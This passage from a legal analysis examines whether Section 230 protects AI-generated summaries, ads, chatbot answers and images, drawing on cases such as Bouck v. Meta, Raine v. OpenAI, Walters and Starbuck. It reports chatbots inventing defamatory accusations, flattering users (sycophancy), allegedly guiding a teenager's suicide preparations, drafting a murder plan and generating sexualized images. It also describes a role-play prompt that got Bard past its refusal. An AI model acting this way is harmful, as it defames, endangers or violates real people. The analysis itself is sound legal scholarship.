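A faithful summary of a patient's false accusation might read "A patient has accused this dentist of reusing a needle," and the falsehood would still be the patient's. Volokh accepts that a program that accurately restates existing material may be immune, following a distinction by another law professor, Derek Bambauer, between repackaging content and producing "new semantic content". The word "digest" in (f)(4) supports the same conclusion. Perault, by contrast, treats summarizing search results as developing text. Gray and Block, in *Beyond the Search Bar*, compare Google's AI-written search summaries to an academic's survey of other people's studies, which is an original contribution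 even though the studies are not the academic's own. They are right that a survey takes work, but a scholar who accurately reports a fraudulent study has not committed the fraud.

The company should therefore win if the summary is faithful, though this is less certain than for a quotation. In August 2026 Crowell still described the treatment of AI summaries as an issue of first impression. The company's position would be weaker if the summary said that the dentist reuses needles without mentioning the patient. Readers would then accept the accusation on the chatbot's authority, and the dentist could argue that this made the accusation more damaging.

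If a summary gets the date of the patient's visit wrong, the accusation is still the patient's. Google's summaries reportedly made a worse error when they stated that the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted to using a chess engine against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player. Niemann had denied it and sued his accusers for $100 million. Gray and Block think the software was probably paraphrasing what he had said about online games he played when he was much younger. His admission was about those games, so the software itself provided the admission about Carlsen.

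Browning calls one version of this error "libel by juxtaposition": a chatbot joins true statements about two people as if they were one person. Every source is accurate and only the combination is false, so only the company can be held responsible for the falsehood. Techdirt's *Liability stories* reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had reached that result under German law after Google's summaries confused two publishers with disreputable companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked pages.

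An American defendant would cite the locksmith case, in which Garland held that Section 230 protected map pins more exact than anything the locksmiths had claimed. But the dishonest firms in that case had claimed to be local, and the pins exaggerated that claim, whereas Niemann made no admission about Carlsen. The case against protection is fairly strong here, though the companies could still argue from the locksmith ruling.

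Satire is more difficult. In May 2024 Google's summaries included advice to eat at least one small rock a day, taken from a joke article in *The Onion* that an engineering-software company had reposted. The advice was close to the original, but the software had dropped the signs that it was a joke. Gray and Block would hold Google responsible, and the comparison with deleting the word "not" supports their view. But a judge could also conclude that *The Onion* had provided the advice and Google had merely failed to recognize the joke.

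If no patient posted anything and the model makes up the story about the needle, the company is the provider. In 2023, ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment accusation against Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Cox told McCarty Carino that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". Garland's refusal to protect invented addresses supports Cox's view, and this is the firmest of the answers against coverage.

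A user who fishes for an accusation does not write the chatbot's answer. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer when Henderson and colleagues asked what Henderson himself was "accused of". When they began the same question with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, along with made-up quotations. None of those allegations were in the prompt. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That is a good argument about whether the company was careless, but getting past a filter does not make the user the author of the output.

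### Dictated text and edited images

A user might instead type "Write a one-star review saying this dentist reused a needle on me." Here the user provided the accusation, and the model only worded it. The company's position resembles that of an editor who fixes a post's spelling, and Henderson and colleagues likewise think that a model which reuses material from the prompt behaves more like a platform. The company should keep its protection, and this is fairly certain as long as the model does what it was told. If the model adds that the patient caught hepatitis, the company provided that claim. The user who posts the review may also be liable for it, but that does not protect the company.

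Images are harder because a request can describe the unlawful element without containing it. If the user uploads a photograph of the dentist and asks for a version in which she is naked, the user supplies the photograph and the idea, but the software makes the body. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused an outcry by producing sexualized images, including some of children. Wyden told Gizmodo that Section 230 does not protect such chatbots. Swift (2026) was more cautious in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, writing that it was unsettled whether US courts would consider a model the creator of its output or only the host of someone else's.

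The better view is that the company and the user are both providers of the naked image, because the model made the image that injures the dentist. The company could argue that it followed instructions, as with the dictated review, but that accusation was complete before the model processed it. The company could also compare itself to the maker of a photo editor, who is not responsible for what customers paint, but those customers do the painting themselves. The answer is less certain than for an invented accusation, because the user chose the feature that makes the image unlawful. If the user had uploaded an image that was already unlawful and asked only for better lighting, the company would have contributed nothing to the wrong.

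### When the model changes hands

These examples assume that one company built the model and runs it, but often several companies are involved. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many businesses also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples.

Because (f)(3) includes anyone responsible in part, fine-tuning will often add a second content provider without removing the first. The exception is when the fine-tuning supplied the unlawful element. Henderson and colleagues mention a man who trained a model on hate speech from the message board 4chan and set it to post there automatically. The original developer could fairly say that the abuse came from someone else.

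The outcome is less clear when a clinic fine-tunes a model to answer questions about appointments and the chatbot makes up an accusation against a rival dentist. The clinic's training examples had nothing to do with the accusation, so the clinic can argue that it is only a user of the developer's service and that the developer provided the accusation. If a court agreed, the clinic would have the Section 230 defense and the developer would not, even though visitors saw the accusation on the clinic's website.

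Sites that host other people's models can make a similar argument. Henderson and colleagues think that such a host probably keeps its protection while the model's creator may not, and they give as an example the chat service of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Protection is easy to accept for a site that offers a model's parameters for download, because the file is itself information from a third party. It is harder to accept for a site that runs the model, because the host's own computers generate the accusation, perhaps under instructions the host wrote. The developer may have finished its work months earlier and never seen the prompt. Under the statute, both can be responsible in part, so a court doesn't have to choose between them.

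The source of the training feedback might also matter. Henderson and colleagues argue that hiring contractors to write and refine answers makes a company look more like the author of its model's speech, while ratings from ordinary users look more like third-party content. They see a conundrum because the contractors' answers are technically safer, while users can corrupt a model that learns from them, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The material contribution test should make this problem smaller than they suggest. A contractor who rewards clear and polite answers has not supplied a story about needles, and a company that relied entirely on its users' ratings would still be running the software that composed the story.

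An open-weight model running offline on a private laptop may not meet the first part of the test, which is rarely a problem for defendants. An interactive computer service must give "multiple users" access to "a computer server", and an offline program may do neither. Henderson and colleagues point out that a developer could easily change this by having the program contact a server for something as small as the current time. A court might not let the defense depend on such a minor change. The change would not help a developer sued over an accusation the model invented, because the developer would still have to show that another person provided the accusation.

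## Court rulings on AI tools inside platforms

Judges have begun to apply Section 230 to the AI tools that platforms use to help advertisers make ads and to remove posts. All of these rulings appear to come from trial judges in the Northern District of California, so they bind no other court. In the most important one, a judge let investors sue Meta for negligence over ads that its AI had allegedly helped to write, then dismissed the case for another reason.

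### The ads in *Bouck v. Meta*

The investors had seen ads on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financiers seemed to offer stock tips. One ad, from an account called "AI Investment", showed Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, and promised returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. The scammers led people who responded into groups on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, where fake advisers recommended shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. As the investors bought, the scammers' accomplices, who had secretly acquired 240 million shares, were selling. When this became known on January 30, the price fell to 15 cents. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million.

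The investors sued Meta over three of its tools for advertisers. Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement that it predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's own pictures and text in different ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. The investors alleged that the scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

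On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case against Meta under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He applied the material contribution test and found that the ads were allegedly unlawful because of the false statements that got people to click. He described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool used that line but also wrote new ones, including "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything objectionable. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such lines without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

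The judge was right about the experiment, in which the journalist had mentioned returns and the software added the further false claim that a "proven system" existed. His conclusion about the investors' own ads was more of a guess, since it relied on what the tool had done for someone else. It was enough at that stage because Section 230 is an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to prove. A plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that leave it in doubt whether Section 230 applies.

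Seeborg also cited with approval an earlier ruling that he read as holding that Meta could lose its protection just by optimizing an ad's appearance to attract more clicks. That reading is hard to reconcile with the material contribution test, because a better layout brings a false ad more victims without making the ad any more false.

### The negligence claim and what Meta knew

Seeborg held that the investors could sue for negligence without showing a "special relationship" with Meta, because they had alleged that Meta "did more than just sit idle" (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The allegation that Meta had helped to write the ads therefore defeated the Section 230 defense and also answered Meta's argument that it owed the investors no duty.

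Meta also relied on the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm but not for physical injury. Seeborg thought the rule did not apply because Meta's contract with its users did not cover this conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy questions this, since the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the rule can apply to parties who have no contract with each other. If that criticism is correct, the negligence claim should have failed no matter who wrote the ads.

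To prove that Meta had aided the fraud, the investors had to show that Meta knew about it. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta replied that software did much of the reviewing, an answer Seeborg called "confounding" because Meta had chosen to give the job to software. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that he penalized Meta for reviewing ads with software instead of not reviewing them at all. After *Stratton Oakmont*, Congress tried to remove this incentive not to review content, but it returns whenever a company loses the Section 230 defense. This is less of a problem for negligence claims, which depend on what a careful company would have noticed, not on what Meta's software "knew".

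The investors' other claims were less successful. The contract claim failed because Meta's terms imposed duties on its users but contained no specific promise about scams. The investors also complained that the ads had targeted them by race or national origin, but Seeborg held that California's civil rights law forbids businesses from excluding customers and does not forbid aiming ads at them.

### *Suddeth v. Meta*: boosting an ad without writing it

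On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit by people whom scammers had impersonated. The ads used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, and quotations falsely attributed to him, to draw people into a WhatsApp group that promoted another Chinese stock. The stock lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes on July 29, 2025.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs said that scammers had uploaded the ads but argued that Meta had "developed" them by using algorithms to make them more visible and effective. Judge Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and relied on *Dyroff*, the Ninth Circuit decision that protects recommendations. The scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' faces and invent their endorsements. This ruling has firmer support than *Bouck*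 because *Dyroff* rejected a similar theory.

The distinction between writing an ad and boosting it makes sense, but how each case was classified depended on what the plaintiffs alleged. Meta may have offered the same AI tools to both groups of scammers. An adviser who finds his face in an ad can't tell whether a criminal or Meta's software wrote its text, and Suddeth's lawyers complained that the full facts were in Meta's "exclusive possession".

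Seeborg let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, but they did not add an allegation about AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, they added a negligence claim and dropped their claims about the ads, conceding that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp chats. Meta called the concession "fatal", and it does look damaging, because the messages in a private chat are clearly the scammers' own. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reported that the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a hearing in August. No decision appears to have followed by early December.

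### *Forrest v. Meta* and the missing records

The earlier ruling that Seeborg cited came in a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Starting in 2019, Forrest found Facebook ads that used his name and face to sell bogus cryptocurrency investments. He complained to the company repeatedly and sued in a California state court in 2021. The judge dismissed his complaint, mainly under Section 230. Forrest then amended the complaint to add detail about Meta's advertising software, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

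In June 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts let much of Forrest's lawsuit against Meta proceed, including the negligence claim. Forrest alleged that Meta's software "ultimately determines" what a finished ad looks like and that some of its tools use generative AI. Pitts conceded that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked or what they had added to the scam ads, but held that he had still raised a factual dispute because the tools could "at least potentially" have contributed to what made the ads illegal. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, thinks other judges would have demanded more detail. That criticism seems fair, since the ruling exposed Meta to years of discovery, but a plaintiff can hardly supply the detail without seeing Meta's records.

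Some of the data on how Meta's software altered the scam ads no longer exists. On August 10, 2026, Pitts found that Meta had failed to preserve it and that the company's conduct showed "gross negligence". Meta said it had taken two years to discover that it had the data. Pitts called that explanation "simply not credible", according to The Standard. He wrote that any reasonable social media company would know that its tools for altering content were central to a Section 230 defense.

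As a remedy, the court will presume that if an ad's delivery records are incomplete, every change the software generated for that ad appeared in a version Meta ran. Meta also has to pay some of Forrest's legal costs. Forrest still has to prove that the changes made an ad false, but where the presumption applies, he does not have to show which changes people saw, which may be impossible now. Other companies that want to use the defense have a strong reason to log what their software adds to users' material.

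### How the *Bouck* investors lost anyway

On June 11, 2026, less than three months after his first ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA). SLUSA bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with" the purchase or sale of certain securities, including the shares in this case. Congress passed it in 1998 to stop plaintiffs' lawyers from suing under state law, as they had begun to do after Congress made federal securities-fraud suits harder to bring in 1995.

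In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Section 230 would have protected Meta if it had only hosted the scammers' ads. The investors avoided that result by alleging that Meta had written some of the false statements. Meta then argued that the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA) barred the suit because it concerned Meta's own alleged false statements in a sale of shares. The investors answered that the ads never mentioned China Liberal and had only led them into the WhatsApp groups. Judge Seeborg of the Northern District of California replied that they were trying to "have it both ways". He reasoned that SLUSA barred the suit if the ads had influenced their decision to buy, and that otherwise Meta had not caused their losses.

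The June order also points to a weakness in the March order. In June, Seeborg treated the supposed endorsements by famous financiers as the falsehood that mattered, but in March his example of Meta's own language was about investment returns. If the scammers supplied the endorsements, Meta could have argued at trial that its software did not contribute the lie that deceived the investors.

On July 17, Judge William Orrick followed Seeborg in dismissing *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, two proposed class actions over other Chinese stocks. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* put the investors' losses at nearly $30 million. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported in August that investors in two related cases had appealed. The Ninth Circuit could decide such an appeal under SLUSA without mentioning Section 230.

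The *Bouck* investors got past Section 230, but their case ended three months later and they recovered no money. Seeborg left them free to sue again under federal securities law. Goldman doubts that they will, because those claims are hard to plead. Such claims also require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless, not just careless.

SLUSA will not protect Meta from every suit of this kind. It does not stop one investor from suing alone, and it does not apply to an AI-written ad for a dangerous diet pill. Forrest is suing over the use of his name and face, not over shares he bought. Lawyers also continue to make the allegation about AI. The law firm BLB&G's *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026), filed in May on behalf of the people of California, alleges that Advantage+ Creative is one of the tools that help scammers make their ads.

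### AI that removes posts

Orrick had already ruled on a different use of AI in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art, sued X after it suspended seven of his accounts, arguing that X should lose its Section 230 protection because it used AI to moderate content. Orrick found no support for this in the statute's text or in earlier decisions. Suspending an account is a publisher's decision, whether an employee or a program makes it.

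Ryan also seems to have argued that the AI system was another information content provider. In *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, Goldman quotes Orrick's answer that the content at issue was what Ryan had posted, regardless of who or what decided to suspend him. X would also have won without Section 230, because its terms let it stop serving anyone for any reason or no reason.

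*Ryan* and *Bouck* are consistent. In both cases, the judge treated the software's work as the company's own, and the results differed because X's software removed material while Meta's allegedly wrote some. If X's system had also posted a false notice on Ryan's page reading "Suspended for selling stolen art", X would have been the provider of that notice, and *Ryan* would protect X from liability for the suspension but not for the notice.

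### Review summaries and search overviews

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI summary of user reviews or the AI overview that a search engine puts above its results. The rulings on ads suggest how a judge might approach these questions. Suppose the online bicycle marketplace uses AI to summarize forty reviews of a model, three of which say that the brakes slip. A customer reads the summary, buys the bicycle, is hurt when the brakes slip, and sues the marketplace for negligence.

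If the summary said "Riders praise the reliable brakes" but no reviewer had written anything like that, the reasoning in *Bouck* would leave the company without a defense.

If the summary accurately reported one reviewer's false claim that the maker had fixed the brakes, the company should keep its protection, as it should for the patient's accusation against the dentist. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read more broadly, to deny protection for anything a model writes rather than repeats verbatim. Even a faithful paraphrase would then count as the company's own. But the line Seeborg was discussing contained a new false claim.

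A summary that said "Most riders are happy" and did not mention the brakes would be harder to classify. The company would argue that choosing which reviews to mention is editing, citing *Suddeth* and *Dyroff*. The customer would argue that the software had turned a mixed set of reviews into a reassuring one, and her argument is stronger the more the omission changes the overall impression. The company's position is also weaker than Meta's in one respect, because the reviewers never asked for a summary, whereas a scammer asks Meta for an ad.

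The law firm Crowell warns that features which generate new text from users' posts could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. It bases this on a California judge's August ruling that personalized feeds are not the platforms' own speech. Losing First Amendment protection seems less likely for summaries, because the judge compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests, and a summary written by a company's software does not reflect a user's interests in that way.

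On a search page, the ranked links and the AI overview would need separate analysis. *Suddeth* supports protecting the ranking, even if a false page comes first, and *Ryan* supports protecting a decision to leave a page out. The overview is closer to the ads in *Bouck* when it makes a claim that none of the linked pages made. *Wolf River v. Google*, one of the lawsuits against makers of generative AI, concerns an overview of this kind.

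## Lawsuits against makers of chatbots and image generators

In *Bouck*, Meta could tell the judge that scammers had supplied most of the ads. The maker of a chatbot usually can't attribute the content to someone else's post, and Section 230 has played only a small part in lawsuits over chatbots. In the leading cases, the companies have mostly relied on other defenses. In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product-liability suits and six defamation suits against AI companies, and many more have followed. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer.

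| Case | Section 230 | What the company argued | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (teenager's suicide) | Not raised in the motion to dismiss | The First Amendment bars the claims; the app is not a product | Most claims went forward in May 2025; the parties later settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (teenager's suicide) | Pleaded in the answer | ChatGPT did not cause the death | Joined with 11 similar cases; apparently no ruling on the defense |
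| Federal murder-suicide case against OpenAI | Not part of the April 2026 ruling | The case should wait for parallel state suits | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI* (Florida State University shooting) | Not among the reported arguments | It could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn | Apparently no ruling yet |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (defamation) | Not a ground for the ruling | The reader knew the accusation was false; ChatGPT warns of errors | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 |
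| *Starbuck v. Google* (defamation) | Not raised in the motion to dismiss | No publication, actual malice or damages | Motion denied in July 2026 |

### Two suits over teenagers' suicides

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot was on Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The lawsuit alleged that the chatbot used sexually suggestive language and asked Setzer whether he "had a plan" for suicide. Garcia's claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive practices.

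The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds, Futurism reported. In May 2025 she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, emphasizes that Conway kept the founders in the case and accepted the allegation that Google had assisted the app while knowing of its dangers. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) said that settlements in this and other Character.AI cases were close. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling by then.

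Adam Raine, a California high school student, died at sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him through preparations for his suicide and offered to help write a note. OpenAI filed its answer on November 25 and, according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*, invoked Section 230. A month earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) had noted that nobody had yet used the law in the chatbot cases.

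An answer is the document in which a defendant responds to each allegation and lists its defenses. A company that leaves out a defense risks losing the right to raise it later, and including one takes almost no effort. OpenAI's inclusion of Section 230 in its answer is therefore weak evidence that the company expects to win on that defense.

The defense has not been tested since. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on February 3 that *Raine* and 11 other California suits proceed together. OpenAI supported the request to combine the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all the cases, including any challenge to the pleadings, until a coordinating judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits in the original request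 involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Some of the other plaintiffs say ChatGPT harmed their mental health.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff in many states can win without proving carelessness. Garcia argued that Florida law treats software applications as products. She also argued that Character.AI's defects included having no age checks and no filter for obscene material, and that these defects are not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

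Conway accepted only part of this. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from ideas or expression within it. The distinction between design and content therefore matters even to a company with no Section 230 defense. A commentary titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) makes the order sound broader than it was.

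The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases blame ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its tendency to prolong conversations, its constant availability, and its "sycophancy", or tendency to flatter and agree with users. Memory and availability are fairly easy to classify as design, since a plaintiff can describe the harm without quoting any of ChatGPT's answers. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it exists only in what the software writes. But training produces this tendency across millions of conversations on different subjects, so it seems closer to a design choice than to an idea. For example, if ChatGPT agrees with a user who thinks his neighbors are spying on him, the defect is its general tendency to agree with almost anything users say.

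Other claims concern only content. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. If the schedule was wrong, the error was like those in the mushroom guide in *Winter*, whose publisher was not strictly liable. Her parents' answer is that ChatGPT wrote for one patient, whereas the guide was written for everyone. They say ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license. That comparison would support a duty of care like a doctor's, and a negligence claim does not require a product in any case.

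Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show what was wrong with it. In states that require proof of a safer alternative design, the plaintiff must do more than object to what ChatGPT said. An expert would have to explain what OpenAI could have changed, such as ending a conversation after repeated signs of danger, and what drawbacks the change would have had for other users.

### Causation through the user's own act

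OpenAI's main defense in *Raine* is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, OpenAI says in its answer that Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

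Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, with some exceptions. Many now ask whether it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. A user's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle that question, because a careless act can be a substantial factor in the death of someone already at risk. But they make it harder to prove that the user would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

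Both sides can use the 100 referrals as evidence. The referrals show that OpenAI had built safeguards and that these often worked. They also suggest that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The family says OpenAI's guidelines conflicted because they required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources but also to "assume best intentions". A jury could decide that the second instruction undermined the first.

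These plaintiffs have better evidence than K.G.M. had in Los Angeles. She had to show what years of scrolling had done to her, whereas the Raines have a transcript. A jury can read both sides of the exchange and see whether the chatbot encouraged a plan the night before the user acted on it. The transcript may also help OpenAI if it shows long refusals or a user who worked hard to get around them.

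OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that the company is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A breach of the terms may reduce what a plaintiff can recover, but it does not make the use unforeseeable. A company that knows teenagers often ignore a rule has a reason to design its product with those teenagers in mind.

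### When the user harms someone else

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her allegation that Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She claims that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

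Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. The argument is good for the question about busy hours, which any student might ask, but weaker for another exchange the article discusses, about whether a mass shooting draws more media attention if children are involved. Much may depend on whether Ikner asked these questions close together, because each affects how the other would be understood.

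OpenAI says it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty is stronger here than in a case like *Raine*. A manufacturer owes care to the people who use its product, and often to bystanders the product could foreseeably injure, but courts are much less willing to require anyone to control or report another adult. Joshi can avoid part of that problem by suing over ChatGPT's answers rather than OpenAI's failure to call the police.

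Section 230 also applies differently to the different parts of Joshi's case. The defense should fail for the answers, because OpenAI's software composed them. But the claim that OpenAI should have reported Ikner depends on his prompts, which OpenAI did not write. The company could argue, citing *Calise*, that a duty to detect dangerous users would force it to monitor third-party content. Joshi could reply that OpenAI only received those prompts and never published them to anyone. Her argument seems better, but OpenAI would have a stronger defense against this claim than against any claim about its answers.

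A company's duty is easier to establish once it knows about a particular user. In April 2026, a California woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing in May. He did not rule on liability. But by then OpenAI knew about one particular man, as the company in *Internet Brands* allegedly knew about two, and it could keep his account locked, as the woman asked, without monitoring every user.

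Another suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a case where a man killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because of parallel suits in state court. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused, partly because the cases alleged different harms, including violence against a third party. Three weeks earlier, he had written in *Bouck* that ad text generated by Meta's software was Meta's own creation. If OpenAI raises Section 230 before him, it will have to explain why that reasoning doesn't also apply to ChatGPT's replies.

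Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging a more direct connection between output and crime. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and escape punishment. If that is true, OpenAI cannot describe the output as neutral information, and its argument that violence was unforeseeable would be much weaker.

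### False accusations and fault

Duty is less of a problem in defamation suits, but the plaintiff has to prove that somebody read the statement and, generally, that the defendant was at fault. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit and it falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. He lost both because of how the journalist received the statement and because he did not prove fault.

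OpenAI first tried to end the case by arguing that the journalist knew the accusation was false and that ChatGPT's terms warn of such errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The judge refused in January 2024, but in May 2025, after discovery, she ruled for OpenAI on largely the same facts. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool despite knowing that it invents things, but the judge held that general knowledge of errors was not enough.

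Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger claim on fault because he complained first. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, describes posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024 in which he told Google that its chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. Google's legal department also received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, produced between August 14 and October 17. They include false claims that he committed rape, shot a man in the leg, and took part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol.

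Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged damages as Tennessee law requires, and had not shown "actual malice", which a public figure must prove. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A plaintiff suing a company must eventually show that the people responsible for the statement had that state of mind.

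The requirement fits AI output badly because no employee chose any of these words. Judge Adams's best answer was that the letters might have reached the people who police Google's chatbots, and that those people might have known of the false statements and done nothing. Kenneth Zeran gave AOL this kind of notice, and it matters again once Section 230 is out of the case. But correcting a chatbot is less straightforward than deleting a post. Google said that Starbuck should have explained how it could have stopped the false answers. Adams found no rule requiring that at this stage, but the point could matter greatly at trial if no reliable fix existed.

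Some of the other allegations are much weaker. Starbuck says that Google's chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted both allegations for the time being because the software could possibly report such things accurately. That is unlikely, because a language model composes answers about its own design in the same way as the answers about Starbuck's criminal record that he is suing over. A federal judge might have ignored the supposed admissions, since federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware courts ask only whether success is conceivable.

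Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because the judge in that case had evidence about what the journalist saw and believed. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers before discovery because she could not tell what wording users had seen. *Starbuck* may therefore still end as *Walters* did. Claims Journal reports that Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over a similar falsehood.

The dentist in the forum example would find fault easier to prove, because a private person usually has to prove only negligence. Publication might be harder, because anyone can see a forum post, but a chatbot's accusation appears on one user's screen and may never appear again in the same words. Publication is easier to prove in Wolf River Electric's suit against Google. The Minnesota solar company says that customers canceled contracts after an AI overview falsely stated that the state's attorney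 general was suing the company. Those customers can testify to what they read and why they left, which would establish both publication and damages.

### Sexual images from Grok

Victims of fake sexual images do not have to show that anyone believed a false statement or acted on bad advice, because the image itself injures them. On January 23, 2026, a South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. According to her complaint, Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), X users could, from December 2025, tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok then posted the result publicly.

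According to the complaint, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The complaint cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of them sexualized women, and a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate of just over three million sexualized images of women, men, and children. On January 8, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the complaint describes as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it.

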